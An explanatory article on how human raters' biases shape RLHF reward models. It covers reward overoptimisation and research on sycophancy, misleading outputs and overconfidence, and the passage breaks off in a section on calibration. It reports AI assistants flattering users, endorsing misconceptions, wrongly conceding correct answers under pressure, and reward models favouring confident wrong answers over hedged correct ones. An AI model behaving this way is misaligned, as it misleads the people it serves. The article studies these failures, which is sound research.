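# Evaluator Sycophancy and Laziness in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

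## How human judgments become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. At that point the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions or be truthful. In RLHF, human raters compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The method therefore inherits the faults in the raters' judgment. Some raters favour an answer because it agrees with the user (evaluator sycophancy), and others choose without doing the checking the task requires (evaluator laziness).

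*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method and used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Most later work copies the version that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT.

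Their starting point was a copy of GPT-3 that had learned to imitate answers written by contractors. This is the base policy ("policy" is the term for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt). Three steps followed:

1. Raters compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts a rater ranked between four and nine answers, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.
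2. The developers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second language model with its output layer changed, so that it returns a single number for any prompt and answer.
3. They adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, so that its answers scored higher on the reward model. No person judged the answers in this step.

Raters compare answers because people score them inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that raters struggled to make fine distinctions with absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

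### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of the early projects used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. The reward difference r(A) − r(B) is then the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The difference would be 0 for an even split and about 2.2 for a 90% preference.

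In training, each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. If answer A beats answer B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the total penalty is lowest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. A wider gap would reduce the penalty on the 60 comparisons A won, but would increase it by more on the 40 it lost.

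The gap depends only on how the raters' choices split, not on their reasons. It would be 0.41 whether raters chose A for its accuracy or for its length. It would also be the same whether every rater wavered or 60% of them firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B.

### Optimising against the scores

The policy's training has a second term besides the reward. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the aim is to maximise

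E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy π, and π_base the base policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the base policy's. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only answers of the kind that the base policy gives, and its scores become unreliable further away. It also keeps the text coherent. The number β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less drifting costs. (Older papers write β for the weight of the penalty itself, so that a large β there means weak pressure.)

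The ideal solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(βr) and rescales. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.41. At β = 1, the trained policy gives them in a ratio of 60 to 40, matching the raters' choices. At β = 5, the ratio is about 88 to 12, so the trained policy favors the higher-reward answer much more strongly than the raters did.

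Best-of-N applies pressure without training the policy further. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing N increases the pressure. The distance from the base policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### When the score rises and quality does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities that are easy to confuse. The true goal is what the developers want, for instance that a program works. Approval is what a rater with limited time decides, for instance that the program looks right after ten minutes. Predicted reward is the reward model's estimate of approval, and it is the only one of the three that training acts on.

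Over-optimisation occurs when the predicted reward keeps rising but performance on the true goal stops improving or gets worse. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall.) In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) saw something similar with real raters. They trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, each under a different amount of optimisation pressure. Light pressure improved the summaries, but heavy pressure made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences.

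Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·ln d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then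 predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline smaller.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that a curve of the same shape as in reinforcement learning fits these methods well.

The main limitation of the gold-model design, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so approval and the true goal are the same thing. The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model departs from its raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments are right. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a check with the same limitation. The researchers split their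 comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. But the same crowd had labelled both halves, so both reward models would learn any mistake common to that crowd, and it would not make their scores diverge.

### Random and systematic error

Whether a rater's mistakes matter depends heavily on what kind they are. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a moment's inattention, are unrelated to the content of the answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the running example, such a rater would turn a 60% preference into 59%, and the reward gap would shrink from 0.41 to about 0.36. The gap would still favour the right answer, and more labels would make its estimate more precise.

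Systematic error favours one kind of answer. If a habit leads raters to choose the worse answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score that answer 0.41 higher than the better one. Collecting a thousand times as many labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Gao and colleagues found that optimising for a reward model's score can make the true reward fall. Independent, normally distributed noise in the score would not explain this. Choosing high scores would partly mean choosing lucky noise, so the true reward would be lower than predicted, but on average it would still rise with the score. They attributed most of the fall to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it had learned from.

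The discussion below covers three rater errors. Agreement bias is the tendency to prefer an answer because it agrees with the user or the rater. Low effort is judging without the necessary checks, whether from choice, time limits or fatigue. Trust in confident answers is taking an assured tone as a sign of truth. Agreement bias and misplaced trust are systematic. Low effort can cause random or systematic errors, because a rater who skips the checks may click at random or judge by length and tone.

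### Who the raters are

Most raters in the early projects were crowdworkers or contractors, hired through platforms such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk or through labelling firms such as Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 and screened them, partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels. The Anthropic team chose its crowdworkers by the quality of their writing, largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Experts with unlimited time come closer to the true goal but cost too much for training at scale. Ordinary users also rate answers, by clicking thumbs up or down or by voting on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where they type a prompt and pick the better of two replies. Because these users judge replies to their own questions, an answer that agrees with the user agrees with the person rating it.

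The projects reported how often two people made the same choice. The table also includes *Safe RLHF* (2023), which compared a single overall judgment with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety.

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other, best of four | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with raters, best of four | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
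| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with raters | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with raters | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters, one overall judgment | 61.7% |
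| *Safe RLHF* | Raters, separate judgments | 69.0% (helpfulness), 66.5% (safety) |

These figures are modest, since guessing would give 25% on a choice among four and 50% on a choice between two. If two raters err independently and equally often, 73% agreement means that each picks the better answer about 84% of the time. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Raters who share a bias agree more often without being right more often, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence against systematic error.

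Raters can also disagree with researchers without being wrong. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. A rater who disagrees with the researchers has made a mistake in the first role but may be doing the job properly in the other two. Coyne suggests that the agreement rates are low partly because vague instructions leave raters unsure of their role.

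Reward models learn what raters have in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy. This was good news for the developers because the models had not merely memorised individual tastes, but a widely shared bias would carry over to new raters just as well.

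### Human comparisons in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, the learned reward came entirely from human comparisons. Human comparisons now play a smaller role. Developers don't need a rater where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, code and formatting. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made such checkable rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning and kept RLHF as a separate later stage, meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and overall interaction quality. For the smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA lists only imitation of example answers and training on checkable rewards.

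For tasks that have no checker, AI judges (language models that rate answers in place of a person) do much of the scoring. The company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its policy model also judges answers against written criteria, and needs only a small set of human annotations to do so.

Other work uses human comparisons to train the model that judges answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained such a judge on data that included votes by Chatbot Arena users. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how this kind of judge works. It reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each and ranks them, and the scores become the reward in RLHF. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead uses human comparisons to train a model that writes marking criteria. The model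 earns reward when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

Raters' errors can still affect the policy indirectly in these ways. These errors matter most for advice, opinion, tone and the decision to contradict a user, because no program can mark those right or wrong.

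## Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user

A chatbot is sycophantic when it endorses a user's claim or self-image in a situation that calls for correction. The standard explanation starts with the raters. If they tend to choose whichever answer sides with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation then makes agreement more common.

Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022 suggested that training on human judgments might have such an effect. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and most later statements of it are based on their results. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta behaved sycophantically. For example, the assistants reviewed an argument more favorably when the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted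 to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. The developers had trained all five using human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues then examined the feedback itself.

### What the preferred answers had in common

They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. To get at the raters' reasons, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted

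P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward difference written as a weighted sum of features. The weights α measure how much each feature counts when the others are equal. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the comparisons held back for testing, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

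No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had one of the largest effects. It stayed near the top when the researchers refitted the model on six different subsets of the data and when they hid one feature at a time, although assertiveness overtook it in some of these runs. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. A six-point effect means a 56% preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, compared with 0.41 for the 60% preference in the running example.

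The weak point of this analysis is that GPT-4 was asked which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Someone who asks for a vegetarian recipe has stated a preference, and a good answer matches it, but the regression counts that match the same way as agreeing with a conspiracy theorist. Controlling for truthfulness removes only part of the problem, since neither a vegetarian recipe nor a beef one is false.

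### Corrections against well-written endorsements

The second test compared truthful answers with answers that agreed with a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health fads, and the rest suggested by GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why the claim was false. The other agreed, and the researchers made it as convincing as they could by best-of-N selection from 4,096 versions. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

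The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The easiest misconceptions included "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest included the belief that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 did worse in one respect, preferring the endorsement 95% of the time when the alternative was a correction with no explanation. It usually preferred a correction that gave reasons, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. These figures do not measure human bias alone, because the reward model was also trained on AI judgments about harmlessness.

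The crowdworkers' errors may not have been caused by agreement bias. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment as testing whether independent raters can distinguish convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods. A worker who chose a response endorsing a misconception may have liked that it agreed with the user, but may just as well have found it persuasive or already believed the misconception. Equally polished falsehoods that contradicted the user would have been a useful control.

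Sharma and colleagues cautiously concluded that human preferences were likely part of the cause. Later papers were not always as cautious. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that later papers widely repeated the explanation without testing it further.

### Raters and personal advice

Most requests for advice contain no checkable misconception. To cover them, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) broadens the definition of sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in company. Social sycophancy is the excessive protection of the user's face. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, accepting a doubtful premise, or siding with whichever party to a quarrel is asking. In reply to open-ended questions, the models tested gave emotional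 validation 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people answering the same kind of question.

Cheng and colleagues then applied these measures to preference data and found that socially sycophantic answers were more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. The pattern held across four datasets, although the differences were small.

An earlier version of the work gives a more detailed picture. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest ways of coping where the user needed to change something. Validation and indirect language are matters of wording, whereas the other two concern what the advice actually recommends. On this evidence raters liked a gentle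 manner, but there was no sign that they wanted the user's assumptions left alone. (For one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the ratings came from GPT-4 and not from people, so even the liking for gentleness is not purely human.)

A gentle manner is also often appropriate. Someone grieving may need comfort more than analysis, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the value of affirmation depends on context. If preferred answers validate the user more often, that is therefore weak evidence of rater error unless we also know whether the user deserved the validation.

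### When agreement is the right answer

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tried to supply that missing information in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees has made no mistake, and a reward model trained on that choice learns something true. Counting such choices as evidence of bias would make good raters seem biased.

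Their AI grader, by default Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, works in two phases. In the first, it finds the claims in the user's message and labels each as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable (for private experiences such as "my boss yelled at me today"). It also assesses how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the second, it rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6).

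Together, the two phases produce a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement, which the grader raises when a reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one of the paper's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. A reply that calls the science complex and still debated is flagged, even though it never says that vaccines cause autism, because it leaves the user thinking the question is open.

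Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena, and 10,964 from Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split each four-way choice into pairs.

Their main measure is a win-loss margin, which is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and excludes ties.

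| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable answer's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this signal weak and say it undermines the simple story that raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right for Community Alignment. In the other two datasets, much of the weakness comes from ties, where both answers agree with the user equally. A reward model learns nothing about agreement from these pairs. When the answers differed in agreement, raters chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time, almost exactly the split in the running example.

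That figure is also consistent with the regression by Sharma and colleagues, which put the preference in HH-RLHF at no more than about 56% with other qualities held equal. The 59% figure doesn't control for other qualities. The two teams broadly agree about the size of the preference but disagree about how much of it is a mistake.

### Where the preference falls

To find out, Bhattacharjee and colleagues broke the margins down by the validity and subject of the user's claim.

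| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

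The results from HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the standard account, reflect well on the raters, who strongly preferred agreement when the user was right but only faintly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, however, the largest margin in the table, +23.4%, occurs where agreement is most misleading. The paper's summary, that the preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, does not describe this dataset well.

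Some of these cells may be small, because the researchers reported any with more than 100 comparisons. With about 100 comparisons, a margin is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena figure would still differ from zero with that much uncertainty, but Community Alignment's −2.3% could easily be zero. Community Alignment's raters in the United States, however, favored answers that agreed with invalid factual claims by a margin of 10.1%, though from only 375 comparisons.

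The flag for inappropriate agreement gives a more direct test. Preferred answers had the flag more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small, but they too are diluted by pairs in which both answers had the flag or neither did. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged exactly one answer in about 15% of comparisons, and raters preferred the flagged answer in 58% of those. The corresponding share was 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

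When HH-RLHF raters chose between an answer that wrongly agreed with the user and one that did not, they picked the one that wrongly agreed more than half the time. This does not prove that the agreement attracted them. Those answers may also have been longer or friendlier, and in Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, one of which may be better overall.

Raters also tended to reject answers that disagreed with the user without good reason. When the grader marked exactly one answer as needlessly challenging a claim, Chatbot Arena voters rejected that answer 74% of the time and HH-RLHF raters rejected it 59% of the time. Some of the overall preference for agreement is therefore a sensible dislike of needless contradiction.

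### How far to trust the grader

All of these figures depend on an AI's opinion of who was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the inappropriate-agreement flag with the majority view of three of the authors on 299 examples, and it matched on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader raised the flag where the people would not have. The flag also matched expert labels on 93% of another 99 examples.

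Other AI graders agreed less well with the default grader. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade many of the same comparisons. Agreement between pairs of graders on whether an answer deserved the flag was between 0.39 and 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on which of two answers was more validating was only 0.29 to 0.41. The default grader flagged 42% of answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%.

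The main result still held. Under all three graders, the margin was positive in every dataset, ranging from 7.1% to 10.6% in HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5% to 3.4% in Community Alignment.

Random grading errors would blur the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the true splits may be further from even than the measured ones. A bias shared by all three models would be a bigger problem. For instance, if they all tend to label fluent answers as validating, some of the apparent preference for agreement comes from raters preferring fluent answers. The breakdown by validity is the most open to doubt, especially for moral claims, where "invalid" means that Gemini judged the user's moral view to be wrong. A rater who preferred the agreeing answer may have held a different view from Gemini's.

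### Can warranted agreement teach unwarranted agreement?

Even if most of the preference for agreement is warranted, the standard account could still be right that training on it produces sycophancy, because preference labels show which answer people preferred "but not why" (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026). Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward.

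This could happen even if every rater is more likely than not to prefer the correct answer. Suppose the user is right in 90% of comparisons, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of these. In the other 10% the user is wrong, and raters prefer the correction 60% of the time. A reward model that can distinguish the two cases learns to score agreement 0.41 higher in the first and 0.41 lower in the second. If it can't distinguish them, it learns from data in which agreement wins 58% of all comparisons (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%). It then scores agreement about 0.32 higher everywhere, including where the user is wrong and every rater leaned towards correction.

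Real reward models fall between these extremes. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the reward models were not applying a blanket rule in favour of agreement. The reason agreement scored higher on the others is less clear. Raters may have rewarded false agreement in similar cases, the reward model may have generalized from cases where the user was right, or it may have been unable to identify the right answer.

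Some evidence weighs against a large spillover. If reward models generalized widely from cases where agreement was warranted, they should favor agreeable answers more often than raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human raters and reports that they favored agreeable answers at similar rates, but that the reward models favored jargon and vagueness much more than the raters did. A reward model could still match the raters' average while favoring agreement too much on false claims and too little on true ones.

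The most direct test would be to train a policy on comparisons in which any agreement with the user is warranted and see whether it becomes sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the human comparisons they graded.

Yang and colleagues followed three small open models through every stage of training. In all three, the preferred answers in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal pattern of activity associated with sycophancy, which the researchers could strengthen or weaken to change how much the model agreed. But training on those preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present before that, once the models had learned to imitate example answers.

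This is a serious problem for any claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o picked the preferred answers for at least one of the models, Tülu 3. Some of the example answers in the earlier stage also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so raters' preferences could have influenced those answers.

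The small margins rule out a strong version of the standard account, in which raters of all kinds like flattery on all subjects. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which some groups of raters reward unwarranted agreement on some subjects. The harm also depends on later training, because optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### Why a rater would side with the user

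Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. The first is politeness. A rater may favour an answer because it is kinder to the user or saves them embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. The second is self-agreement, in which the rater prefers the answer that matches their own belief, which the user happens to share.

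The preference for gentle wording that Cheng and colleagues found fits the first explanation. So does the data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which raters generally favoured agreement more when the user sounded defensive. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was +21.8% when users seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4% when they invited it. When users invited disagreement and were wrong, the margin fell to −3.5%. This fits the explanation because it isn't rude to contradict someone who has asked for criticism. But Chatbot Arena users rate the answers they receive, so defensive users who wanted to hear that they were right would produce the same numbers.

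The two explanations have different consequences for how developers should collect comparisons. A polite rater favours answers that agree with any user, while a rater who favours their own views prefers agreement only when the user shares those views, and otherwise prefers answers that correct the user.

Suppose half the population holds some misconception, and everyone picks the answer that matches their own belief 70% of the time. If strangers rate the answers, only half the users with the misconception get a rater who shares it, so the agreeing answer wins 50% of the time and the reward gap is zero. If users rate the answers to their own prompts, the rater always shares the user's misconception, so the agreeing answer wins 70% of the time and the gap is about 0.85.

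The contrast is sharper when only a fifth of people hold the misconception. People rating someone else's prompts then prefer the correction 62% of the time, while users rating their own prompts still prefer agreement 70% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users are riskier training data than ratings from a panel of strangers, even if both groups are equally careful.

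The three datasets offer at best suggestive evidence on whether raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, has by far the largest margin on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. HH-RLHF, which asked crowdworkers to judge as though the requests were their own, has a much smaller one. But HH-RLHF has the larger margin overall, and on invalid claims from users who welcomed disagreement, its margin was +6.7%, compared with −3.5% for Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their raters, instructions, subjects and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these could matter more than who wrote the prompt. A proper test would have the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger judge the same pair of answers.

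## Raters who trust confident, long and polished answers

In some versions of the regression by Sharma and colleagues, an assertive tone increased raters' preference for an answer more than agreement with the user did. Checking one factual claim can take several minutes, but a rater can tell at a glance that an answer sounds confident, runs to five paragraphs or has neat bullet points. Length and formatting can therefore mislead raters in the same way as tone.

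### Errors that an assertive tone hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran two experiments with crowdworkers. The first examined what a single quality score captures. Four language models and human writers supplied 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes and refusals to answer a reasonable request. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score.

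Refusals lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did inconsistency, where an answer misstates something in the user's request. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals. If the people marking errors missed many factual mistakes, the regression would underestimate how much the people scoring quality minded them.

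The researchers also included decoys, which were answers a model had written for a different prompt. A decoy is irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge accuracy regardless of the prompt. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the decoys. Their general impression of an answer had apparently affected their judgment of its facts.

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the prompts. Some told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, others to be cautious and uncertain, and a further pair asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers saw only the answers. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues marked 300 of the examples for each kind of error themselves.

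The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the authors did, and this gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the authors found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. The comparison also excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the instruction to be cautious.

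A third group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation alone does not show that assertiveness raises scores. Better answers may sound more assured, or raters may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good. The hidden instructions also changed the content. When told to be cautious, one model answered a request for a sloe gin recipe by explaining how to make ordinary gin, which deserves a low score in any tone. The count of missed errors is better evidence because the crowdworkers and the authors judged the same kinds of answer, so a change in content should affect both counts.

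### Reward models and hedging

The bias can reach a trained model only if it is in the comparisons or the reward model. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined both. The researchers searched four comparison datasets, one of them synthetic, for expressions of certainty and for hedges such as "I think". Raters did not favour certainty, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers about 9% less often than plain ones.

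On this evidence, raters dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. Hosking and colleagues' results fit that reading, since cautious answers scored worst and assertive ones scored only slightly better than ordinary ones. Answers can also sound certain without emphasis. In a separate experiment for *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw only the start of an assistant's reply about obscure capital cities and decided whether to trust it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the assistant hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

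The researchers then tested an open reward model trained on the four datasets. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged would mean that raters prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than any in the data. Part of the gap may be an artifact of the test, because the reward model scored only openings such as "I think it's", not complete answers.

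Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, kept the wording of answers identical and appended a confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, even for answers that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. When the researchers attached low confidence to the better answer and high confidence to the worse one, the worse answer won much more often than before. Training data rarely contains such scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this preference directly from raters. They seem to have generalised it from something else in the data.

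The pattern holds in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer also made the models less likely to score it above a wrong one, which cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

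Some penalties for hedging are justified. A user who asks for the boiling point of water is better off without "I'm not entirely sure". Fein and colleagues say that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The penalty is a fault when it is large enough to put a hedged correct answer below a wrong one, or when it applies to answers that should be tentative.

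### What happens to calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

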